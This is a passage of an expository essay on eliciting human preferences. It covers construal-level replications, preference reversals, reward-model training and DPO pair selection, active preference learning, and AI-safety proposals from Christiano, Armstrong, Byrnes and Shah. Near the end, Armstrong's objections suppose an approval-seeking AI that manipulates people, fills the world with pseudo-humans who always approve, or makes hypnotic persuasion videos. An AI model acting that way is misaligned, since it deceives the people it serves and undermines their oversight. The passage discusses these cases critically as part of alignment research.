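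Trope and Liberman expect people to think about hypothetical events much as they think about distant ones. If they are right, people asked about idealised options will give too much weight to the attractions and too little to the practical drawbacks. A tenant who hates commuting (k = 3) might then answer as if k were 1. In the first flat example, that left the learner doing worse than if it had asked nothing. The same would happen if the agent asked about real flats long before the move.

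Large replications have mostly failed to find the mental shift behind this prediction. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, collected data from 11,775 people in 78 labs. They used the activity descriptions to test four kinds of distance, two of which repeated earlier studies:

| Distance | Far and near conditions | Original effect | New effect |
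|---|---|---|---|
| Time | next year, tomorrow | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | a distant city, the home city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | a 5% chance, a 95% chance | – | 0.03 |
| Social | a dissimilar person, a similar one | – | −0.27 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers fit the theory. With an effect of 0.92, a random person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time, compared with 52% for an effect of 0.08. The negative social effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for how pleasant the descriptions sounded. The likelihood test comes closest to idealised options and showed no significant effect, though even its unlikely condition had a 5% chance of happening.

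*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected studies with samples two and a half times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate. Defenders of the theory dispute the multi-lab result in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, objecting that many participants were inattentive, that some weren't native speakers of the study's language, and that some instructions about distance were weak or confusing. They also report a new study that found an effect of time.

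These tests concern how abstractly people think, not how they weigh interest against difficulty. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only the multi-lab project as a replication of the 1998 paper, *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations*, and that project didn't repeat the choice of assignments. The students may have behaved as reported for another reason, such as expecting more free time later. But a designer who adjusted people's answers to correct for distance would be relying on a mechanism that large studies can barely detect.

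### Two bets, two rankings

So far the problem has been that hypothetical answers may depart from what people really prefer. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic questioned whether there is always a settled preference to depart from. They argued for the view, which Ghafouri and colleagues later took up, that people often construct their preferences while answering. Their best-known evidence, which they first published in 1971, is preference reversal. Here is an example with invented numbers:

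| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings | Lowest price the owner would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | $10 | $9.00 | $8 |
| Long shot | 15% | $65 | $9.75 | $14 |

The person picks the safe bet when asked which they would rather have, but puts a higher value on the long shot when asked to price each one. No single reward function fits both answers. If the person acted on both, a trader could profit. Starting with the long shot, the person would swap it for the safe bet, sell the safe bet for $8, and buy back the long shot at the $14 they think it is worth, ending up with the original bet and $6 less.

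The usual explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the prize, which is also in dollars, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. A learner would therefore infer that this person avoids risk if it asked for choices, and the opposite if it asked for prices.

Preference reversals occur even when the bets are real. Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that proper incentives would remove the effect, but it persisted in their 1979 experiments. Both bets were feasible and the money was real, so the conflict came from the form of the question.

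The opposing view is that people have stable preferences and answer with some error, as the Boltzmann model assumes. This view can partly explain the reversals too. No careful person would price the safe bet above $10, but a careless price for the long shot could be anything up to $65, so random mistakes alone would tend to inflate the long shot's price more. Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback. If so, early answers are the least reliable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies which found that first choices in an unfamiliar setting can be unstable. This instability could affect judgements of idealised options, since people nearly always make them in an unfamiliar setting.

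### Who should get the kidney?

Deciding who gets a scarce kidney is unfamiliar to most people, and researchers have proposed using the public's answers to guide such decisions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answers from one day to the next. Participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order. The larger of the two studies recruited 82 people, and the analysis included the 52 who answered at least half the questions.

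People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, but B had waited two years longer and could work more hours afterwards. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

People's answers were less stable when their estimated priorities favoured the two patients almost equally, which fits the Boltzmann model. Haste doesn't seem to explain the instability, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't seem to explain it either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, just like the hard ones.

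Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's priorities changed from day to day. They fitted a separate statistical model to each day's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Models fitted to answers from an artificial decision-maker with a fixed rule agreed on 89%. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. However, the artificial decision-maker never made a mistake. A person with fixed priorities who sometimes erred on close calls would also score below 89%, so the comparison can't separate changing priorities from noisy answers.

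*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time, so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing moods. This should also help with slips, but it wouldn't expose a preference reversal. Someone could choose the safe bet every day for two weeks and still put a higher price on the long shot, and detecting this would require a different form of question. Repetition also can't show what people would choose if the kidney were real. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or patients might answer differently.

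Keswani and colleagues studied how unstable answers affect active learning, in which a learner uses earlier answers to choose the next question. They simulated people answering up to 50 comparisons and tested two active methods against random questions. One of the active methods chose questions by information gain.

In one test, the simulated person's priorities changed partway through. When patients had five features, the information-gain method usually recovered and again did better than random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because their questions were based on answers that no longer applied. The active methods also lost most of their advantage when people decided in a way the learner's model couldn't represent, such as by if-then rules instead of a weighted sum.

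Another test bears on whether preferences are stable or constructed. Keswani and colleagues modelled inconsistency in two ways. Under response noise, a person has fixed weights but makes errors when comparing the options' weighted totals. Under preference noise, the person draws new weights around an average for every question. Choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random under response noise, even when there was a lot of it. Under preference noise, the two methods performed almost the same at nearly every noise level tested.

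A simplified case suggests one reason. Suppose two patients differ only in how many hours they could work after the transplant, and a person gives each unit of that difference an average weight of 1. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1, either in the comparison or in the weight. The person then favours the patient who could work more this often:

| Difference between the patients | Response noise | Preference noise |
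|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 84% | 84% |
| 2 units | 98% | 84% |
| 3 units | 99.9% | 84% |

Under response noise, a wider gap between the patients makes the error less likely to change the answer. Under preference noise, the weight falls below zero for 16% of questions, and the person then favours the other patient however wide the gap is. A learner that invents patients with more extreme differences will therefore get clearer answers from someone with fixed priorities, but not from someone whose priorities shift with each question.

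## Rating the answers of language models

Companies that train language models also have to choose between close comparisons and extreme ones. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find this easier than writing an ideal answer, especially for qualities such as tone that have no single correct form. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, in which two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa but warned that this might have changed. The rater preferred the second answer.

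A reward model learns to predict these choices. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a score. The Boltzmann formula then turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If the Ramaphosa answer already scores 3 points higher, that probability is 5% and the scores change little. If the two scores are equal, it is 50% and the change is about ten times as large.

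The developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), applies the same formula directly to the language model, so it needs no separate reward model.

### Answers the model can't write yet

A feasible option is an answer that the model currently gives. An idealised option is an answer that a person or a stronger model has written or edited to be better than the model can manage. The rater can read the idealised answer in full and doesn't have to imagine it. Such an answer may also become feasible, since training aims to make the model write answers like it.

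Edited answers can also isolate a single difference. The Ramaphosa answer was more accurate, longer and more cautious than its rival, so the rater's choice doesn't show which of these mattered. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that if some features always occur together, no amount of data will separate their effects. For example, questions about work may always get formal answers. Letting raters write their own prompts can also mislead a reward model. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they get, so the model may predict that everyone likes jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend intervening in what raters see instead of relying on whatever pairs turn up. *DCRM* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which a stronger model revises the rejected answer so that the two versions differ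 as little as possible.

### Which pairs improve the model most

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how the quality of each answer affects training. They collected five answers to each of about 41,600 prompts, had a reward model rank them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. The model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation, before this training. Afterwards it scored:

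| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| low | worst | 25.8 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 |
| high | worst | 30.9 |
| best | worst | 36.5 |
| best | low | 34.5 |
| best | medium | 34.2 |
| best | high | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen answer helped far more than changing the rejected one. In the first four rows, the gap between the answers also widens, so Pan and colleagues ran another test to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

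They also prove that DPO can't make a good answer more likely if it never appears in a comparison. The proof in effect treats every answer as separate. But a real network that learns to favour one answer will also favour similar ones. Still, the result supports including answers better than the model's own in the comparisons.

If the preferred answer is always an idealised one from outside the model, comparing it with the model's own answer may add little to using it as a demonstration. Pan and colleagues paired fixed high-quality answers with the model's current answers, which they always treated as rejected. The model trained this way scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for a model trained only to imitate the high-quality answers.

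Mixing the model's own answers with answers from other sources seems to work well. When 10% of the data included rejected answers from the model itself, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor. *AIR* (2025) also recommends pairing one answer from the model with one from another source.

Advice on how far apart the scores of paired answers should be seems to conflict. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that answers with a large gap are easy to tell apart, so they teach the model little. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found that gaps of 1 gave the worst results and gaps of 3 or more mostly gave the best. *AIR* favours gaps of 2 or 3. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also got poor results from small gaps, but it got better results from pairing answers two standard deviations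 above and below the average than from pairing the best answer with the worst.

These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the real gap from the gap the model predicts. A large real gap makes the label more reliable, which matters when the labels come from an automatic scorer that sometimes makes mistakes, but the label is redundant if the model already predicts a large gap. The most useful pair is therefore one with a large real gap that the model doesn't yet predict.

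These results are about which pairs make a language model write better answers. Most of the experiments used automatic scorers instead of human raters, so they provide little evidence about which pairs would reveal what people want.

### Choosing pairs that are still in doubt

Active methods choose which pairs to show raters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the aim of predicting correctly, for every pair in a collection, which answer people prefer. Their simpler method represents each pair by the differences between its two answers and learns a weight for each difference. After every label it calculates an estimated gap in reward for each pair and a margin of error around it. It then asks about the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty:

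remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

If the result is negative, the whole range of plausible gaps lies on one side of zero, so the learner already knows which answer is better. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
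| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

G-optimal design, a standard method from experimental design, is meant to shrink the largest margin of error, so it would select pair 1, although the better answer there is no longer in doubt. Uncertainty sampling, another common method, would select pair 3 because it has the smallest estimated gap. Zhao and Jun's method selects pair 2.

They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose each of d pairs tests a separate feature, and the gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. A method based on the G-optimal rule keeps asking about all the pairs in turn and needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also give a more elaborate algorithm and prove that, as long as no gap is too large,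 the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of the best possible.

But in this example about half of the 200 labels go to a single pair of answers on which people split 52.5% to 47.5%. Choosing the wrong answer there would leave a user almost no worse off, so a learner that chose queries by their value of information would stop much earlier. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the answers correctly, not just identify the best one.

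They tested the simpler method on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. It selected comparisons to label in batches of 50 and trained only the last layer of the reward model. Across 50 runs, it predicted preferences in unseen pairs more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design, which reduces overall uncertainty about the weights, did well early but then stalled. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later.

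In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. Zhao and Jun's method did better than all five alternatives, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun didn't train a language model on the resulting rewards, and they leave open how much the gains would matter in such training.

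The method chooses from answers that models have already written, unlike Vendrov and colleagues' search, which composed new products to suit the question. It also assumes that raters have fixed preferences and make Boltzmann errors. If they don't, a method that seeks out close pairs will ask most often about the pairs where raters' choices are least stable, as Boerstler and colleagues found for choices between kidney patients.

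### Do ratings reflect preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One PRISM rater saw a model reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14.

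They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. In three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, however, the averages differed by 15 points, a difference that adding more raters would not remove.

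Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters into a more and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The paper's summary describes this as the effect of removing the inconsistent raters, but removing half of the raters would move the overall average by only about half as much. According to the summary, removing them also flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, a result that comes from simulated panels of five raters. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, so removing either half changes some verdicts.

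The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, rather than using repeated questions. Someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives 5 to a question about where a chief executive studied and 90 to a request for a stranger's home address, even though the second person may have read more carefully. This could partly explain why the "inconsistent" raters seemed more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing or discounting such raters produces a better reward model.

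Finally, they ran a small survey in which 15 people scored the harm of two pairs of reworded prompts. Rewording shifted the score by 17.7 points on average, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair (p = 0.025). Two pairs are too few to tell how common such effects are. Only two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more, so an average shift of 17.7 is possible only if those two changed their scores by much more, and the result may depend heavily on them. The rewording may also have changed the meaning. In one version, the user asked how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them". In the other, someone studying penetration testing asked for detailed steps, which a careful reader could reasonably find more worrying.

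Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferring A to B in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference, and that training on it is defensible. With β = 1, a 75% preference rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1. They object to treating all variation this way, because some of it comes from people with no view and some from wording that the model should ignore. To tell these apart, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's questions and, where the budget allows, rewording some. In their example, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

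### "Best" is not the reverse of "worst"

Reward models are sensitive to wording too. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten of them the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every answer in its vocabulary of between 128,000 and 256,000 words and word fragments. One model scored "LOVE" highest and "pathologist" almost as low as "killers".

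The reward models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones when the question was about the greatest thing, and the reverse when it was about something bad. If the models had treated "best" and "worst" as exact opposites, each word's score would have changed sign and the spacing between words would have stayed the same. Developers therefore can't find out what a reward model ranks as worst by reversing its ranking of what is best. Christian and colleagues compare this asymmetry to framing effects in people.

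The question is extreme because it puts no limit on the options. Raters rarely compare one-word answers to anything like it, so the scores partly reflect how the models extrapolate. The models also overvalued common words and gave low scores to mentions of some groups, including Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suspect the low scores are a side effect of training models to be harmless.

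### Annotation as survey design

Survey researchers have long dealt with problems of wording and inconsistent answers. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) noted that few AI researchers have any training in collecting data and urged them to learn from survey research. D'Alonzo and colleagues apply survey standards to the rating of language models and find that current practice falls short. In a good survey, researchers define whose opinions they mean to represent, check that their questions measure what they should, and justify how they combine the answers. Developers often tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or merge them into a single verdict.

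Ghafouri and colleagues show how rating can go wrong even when raters are perfectly consistent. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeating the questions wouldn't expose the problem, because each rater would give the same answers again. The developer might mistake these different interpretations for differences in what people want.

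D'Alonzo and colleagues add that rating also works as content moderation, because it determines what a model may output. They read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and conclude that the company discloses too little for outsiders to judge whose views its models reflect.

### Letting the model ask in its own words

Choosing between two answers also limits what the rater can tell the learner. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, instead had a language model interview people. In the three versions of their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model invents examples for the person to judge, asks yes-or-no questions, or asks open-ended questions such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. People can answer at any length in every version.

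The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. Each spent up to five minutes answering questions or, in a comparison group, writing a description of what they wanted. They then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4, which had also conducted the interviews, predicted their judgements from what they had written. The three tasks were:

- **Recommending articles.** Participants said which of 16 real newspaper and magazine articles they would like to read.
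- **Moral reasoning.** They judged whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 scenarios, for instance if the thief was hungry or the owner had stolen the bread first.
- **Checking email addresses.** They judged whether 54 addresses had a valid format.

Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 gave each person's actual judgements, and scored methods higher if they improved the predictions quickly. Open-ended questions did better than every alternative for articles and email addresses, and about as well as people's own descriptions for moral reasoning. In the email task, however, only the version with invented examples was significantly better than asking nothing. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

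In the version with invented examples, the model made up options that could easily exist, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine". These options are idealised only in the mild sense that nobody can supply them on request. Li and colleagues' examples of the other two kinds of question ask about general tastes, such as whether someone enjoys articles on health, rather than about particular options. In the moral task, the test cases themselves were hypothetical, and few participants will ever face a decision like whether to steal bread. The study therefore shows that the interviews help to predict what people will say about imagined thefts, which may differ from what they would do.

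Li and colleagues also tried asking about real articles from a collection of 160,000, chosen either at random or to cover different topics. GATE's open-ended questions did better than both methods, and so did at least one other version of GATE. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using invented articles instead of real ones, because the open-ended questions weren't about particular articles, and because GATE adapted its questions to earlier answers while the other two methods didn't. GATE doesn't explicitly measure a question's value. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, whereas newer assistants such as Dong and colleagues' calculate how each answer would change what they do.

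Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's minds. For each test case, about the same share of people answered yes after an interview as after writing a description. But this compares averages between groups, which can match even when many individuals change their answers, as the scores for the two software questions in PluriHarms show. A better check would have the same people judge the test cases before and after the interview.

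## Proposals for advanced AI: asking about distant futures or the task at hand

The interviewer that Li and colleagues built only had to predict which articles a person would read, or when that person would excuse a thief. People who worry about far more capable systems ask what an AI must learn before it can safely act for someone over many years, in situations nobody has faced yet. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes two extremes in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital.

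An ambitious value learner works out what people want in the very long run. If its user died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. It may take steps that its user would never have chosen. A narrow value learner works out what its user is trying to do now, such as arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes that the user would recognise, but it doesn't replace the user's plans with better ones.

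Narrow and ambitious value learning call for different queries. A narrow learner can ask whether you would rather be booked for Tuesday at nine, which means moving a colleague's meeting, or Wednesday at two. Both options are feasible, and you will soon find out whether you chose well. An ambitious learner would need to ask whether you prefer a world of ten billion very happy people or one of a hundred billion moderately happy people. Nobody can give you either world, so you will never find out whether your answer was right.

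Christiano thinks the ambitious approach is the natural one in theory but very hard. People are unsure about population ethics and about which creatures matter, and they often give conflicting answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. He doesn't see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The narrow approach looks manageable, but a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and a learner that only fixes recognisable errors would miss most of that benefit.

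He defends the narrow approach by arguing that some present goals have far-reaching effects, such as staying in control of AI systems, gaining resources, and understanding better what one wants. A learner could pursue those goals as ingeniously as it can and leave the distant questions to its users. It could also help them deliberate with fewer errors, or carry out sophisticated plans one short-term goal at a time. Because it can keep asking as circumstances change, it doesn't need their views on a strange future until that future is close. This is like the letting agent's option of waiting until next month's flats are listed. The narrow approach fails if the AI has to commit itself before the real options are known, or if it misunderstands what "staying in control" means.

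### Pricing a violin

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to build something closer to the ambitious kind of learner out of very small questions. A partial preference, in his terms, is a comparison that someone makes inside their own mental picture of a situation, along one dimension and with everything else held fixed. "I'd rather be rich than poor" is an example. If J(A, B) is the person's judgement of A against B, its sign shows which they prefer and its size shows how strongly, and

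J(A, B) = −J(B, A)

At any moment people have few such comparisons in mind, so something has to prompt them. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes the prompt as a short intervention, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes the person imagine a situation and judge it. The prompt can raise a question that is new to them, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. But it must be brief, and it must be the first such prompt in a given period, perhaps a week, so that the learner records the person's values without reshaping them. The imagined option can be highly idealised while the person judging it barely changes, whereas asking what a wiser version of them would want idealises the person instead.

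Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines someone pricing a small violin. The answers vary with the time of day and with whether the question (truthfully) calls the violin "handmade". Here is a version with invented numbers, for 20 hypothetical questions:

| Time | Questions | Average price, plain description | Average price, "handmade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 8 | $3 | $5 |
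| Midday | 8 | $5 | $7 |
| Evening | 4 | $7 | $9 |

At each time, half the questions use one description and half use the other. The plain average of all 20 answers is $5.60. Armstrong's wider plan turns such answers into a single utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. It works roughly as follows.

1. Collect the partial preferences and their strengths.
2. Work out what the concepts in them refer to. The learner has to connect "handmade" in the person's head with something in the world.
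3. Group similar preferences and extend them to cases the person never considered.
4. Put the strengths on a common scale and add the preferences up. Since the evening has fewer answers, the learner might count the three times of day equally, which raises the price to $6.
5. Adjust the weights by the person's preferences about their own preferences. If they don't want a flattering word to affect what they pay, the learner ignores the "handmade" column and gets $5. If they sincerely value handmade things, it uses only that column and gets $7.

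The same answers support several prices, and the choice between them depends mostly on the last two steps. The learner could also decide that the evening self is the truest one and pay $8, the average of all the evening answers.

The AI could never ask all 20 questions because, as Armstrong notes, the person's attitude to the violin would have changed after one or two. He therefore wants the AI to use patterns from elsewhere to estimate what people would have answered. For example, if this person values everything more highly in the evening, the AI needs only one evening answer about the violin to correct for the time of day. Most one-step hypotheticals would never be asked.

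Armstrong would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, because familiar concepts may break down in them. If a machine could copy the violin exactly, "handmade" might no longer describe anything the person cares about. The usual Boltzmann learner uses a single β, so it doesn't discount these answers. But the discount also limits how much the learner can gain from unusual questions, since it applies in just the cases where the learner has no other evidence.

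### Objections to building values this way

A reader, tailcalled, asked Armstrong why later answers should count as tainted, when people's opinions usually become more valid the longer they think. Armstrong's rule protects against a questioner who has a stake in the answer, but with an honest questioner it loses the benefit of reflection. Keswani and colleagues' evidence on unfamiliar choices suggests that first answers can be the least stable.

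The wording of the prompt may determine which mental picture a person forms. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of a relic that could be saved by sacrificing a life. Someone might think that no mere object is worth a life, or that a few lives are worth sacrificing for something millions have worshipped. Each is a simple partial preference because it comes from one picture and one comparison. Armstrong wants to distinguish these from composite preferences, which come from a longer chain of reasoning that draws on several pictures. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he says that one-step hypotheticals do a bit of both uncovering hidden preferences and forcing people to invent them. He expects them to produce more contradictions than ordinary questions do, but thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

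*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that most of the difficulty lies in steps the plan passes over quickly. To extract a partial preference, the AI must already be good at inferring the mental picture behind an answer. Preferences about preferences are a poor guide, because people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine applied them. The computer scientist Wei Dai made a similar complaint about step 3. Dai values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell which physical systems have them, and doubted that standard machine learning could identify them. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet, but placed the problem in step 2.

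The discussion below *Some Comments* contains a good case for idealised questions. Two people may both say they want to stay healthy, but one would be happy to become a cyborg and the other wants to keep a body of flesh. Questions about feasible treatments won't reveal this difference, because today's medicine never presents a choice on which the two would disagree. One commenter suggested that the AI find every reasonable way to extend a person's answers to new situations, invent examples where those extensions disagree, and ask the person about them. The reply was that people give contradictory and poorly considered answers about remote situations, so the questions that best distinguish between the extensions may get the worst answers. Mindermann and colleagues' method carries the same risk when it asks designers to compare two bad behaviours.

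Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, doubts that an AI needs a full account of someone's values. It could instead learn from videos what people widely regard as uncontroversial and helpful, and do only that. In one version, it would carry out a plan only if the plan had less than a 1% match with ideas such as "I'm causing destruction" or "my supervisor wouldn't like this". Such a system would hardly need to ask about distant futures, because it would avoid bringing them about until people had formed a view on them.

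Armstrong objects that ordinary-looking behaviour can have extraordinary effects. For example, an AI might make a video to persuade someone of something reasonable, using colours that happen to hypnotise that particular viewer. Byrnes answers that this objection applies to an AI trained to get good grades from human observers, who would see nothing wrong with the video. He is describing an AI that checks its own understanding of its whole plan against its concept of helpful behaviour, which should catch a plan that relies on hypnosis. This answer is fair in principle, but it requires the AI's concept of helpfulness to stay sound while the AI searches for plans that satisfy it, and Byrnes did not claim to know how to build such an AI.

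### Asking people how they want to be asked

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the papers by Mindermann and colleagues and Freedman and colleagues, argues that an AI with the right motivation can leave the hard questions about values to people. In Armstrong's account of the argument, the AI would present the feasible options and their consequences informatively and ask which we prefer. If our answer would depend on the wording, it would ask how we want to be asked. Armstrong compares this to a scaled-up version of informed consent. Shah's argument fits Christiano's later definition of an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Shah read that definition as a proposal to build a system that tries to help before anyone has defined exactly what would help.

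Armstrong thinks success depends almost entirely on the AI's motivation. An AI that merely had to obtain human approval might manipulate people into giving it, or fill the universe with pseudo-humans who always approve. Even a well-meaning AI has to know when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is pointless unless a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The AI also has to recognise which wordings would bring out a genuine preference. All of this is easier for an AI that already knows what we value, and Armstrong doubts that an AI without that knowledge could do it.

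Shah replied that Alice could help Bob in this way without knowing what Bob would want after long reflection. She could even help an alien, though she would make mistakes. These probably wouldn't be catastrophic unless the alien had very odd values, such as considering the utterance of a certain word the worst thing possible. Armstrong answered that Alice would need a theory of how the alien's mind works, or she would just project human assumptions onto it. Shah agreed, and said Alice should learn that theory first and be very conservative until she had.

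Armstrong doubts, on theoretical grounds, that she could. No amount of data on behaviour, or even a complete map of a brain, can settle which acts express preferences and which are mistakes, so some assumptions must come from outside the data. But he accepts that it is unclear whether the AI would need a few trivial assumptions or many subtle ones, and the dispute with Shah depends on the answer. People manage to help each other with whatever assumptions they share, which favours Shah's view when the AI is helping people in familiar circumstances.

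Being conservative also requires some knowledge of values, since people's values determine which changes are dangerous. In a comment on *General alignment plus human values*, Shah grants this but calls it a weak conclusion, because even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a lot of information about human values. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a lack of such knowledge looks like an even smaller obstacle. Armstrong has not moved towards Shah's view. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, he put the problem of extending human concepts to new situations at "the very center" of alignment.

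### Does the question about questions settle anything?

The answer to a question about how to ask can also depend on its wording. Suppose an AI assistant is arranging care for someone's elderly mother. The person says yes when asked whether the home should alert them if she falls, but no when asked whether there should be a camera in her bedroom, although both questions describe the same device. Following Shah's rule, the assistant asks how it should word the question. The person says yes to both "Do you want the full details?" and "Shall I spare you the technical details?", so the assistant seems to need a third question about how to word the second.

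In this case the assistant can avoid the third question. One of the original wordings left out the camera, and the other left out the alert. If the assistant describes the device completely, alongside a floor sensor that costs more and misses some falls, the person may give the same answer however the choice is phrased. Shah's requirement to show consequences therefore removes some conflicts before the assistant needs to ask a question about questions. The assistant can also stop if the remaining conflict doesn't affect the choice, for instance if the person would choose the sensor after either the full description or the short one.

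For the rest, asking people how they want to be asked may well help. Suppose wording changes the answer to 30% of questions at every level, independently. Then 9% remain unsettled after the second level and 2.7% after the third. One answer at the second level, such as "always tell me the drawbacks first", can also cover hundreds of later questions. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because someone whose answers about their mother's care depend on wording may be just as easily swayed when asked how to discuss it.

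Agreement at a higher level doesn't show that the answer is sound either, because an AI that could elicit any answer could also elicit consistent ones. Armstrong considers having the AI move up a level whenever it has that power, but points out that a sufficiently persuasive AI would always have it. Such an AI would have to go through the whole procedure even to move six centimetres.

Asking people which questions to ask them can shorten the regress but can't end it by itself, because somebody still has to choose the wording of the first question and a rule for stopping. Armstrong's plan also depends on a designer's choice. It applies people's preferences about preferences from the highest level down, but it combines those at the top by a standard method that the designer picked, even if the people concerned would reject it. Shah's version at least lets the person object during the conversation.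 If no level gives a stable answer, the assistant could choose something reversible, such as a month's trial of the sensor, and ask again once the person has lived with it.

### Learning from the lives people would choose

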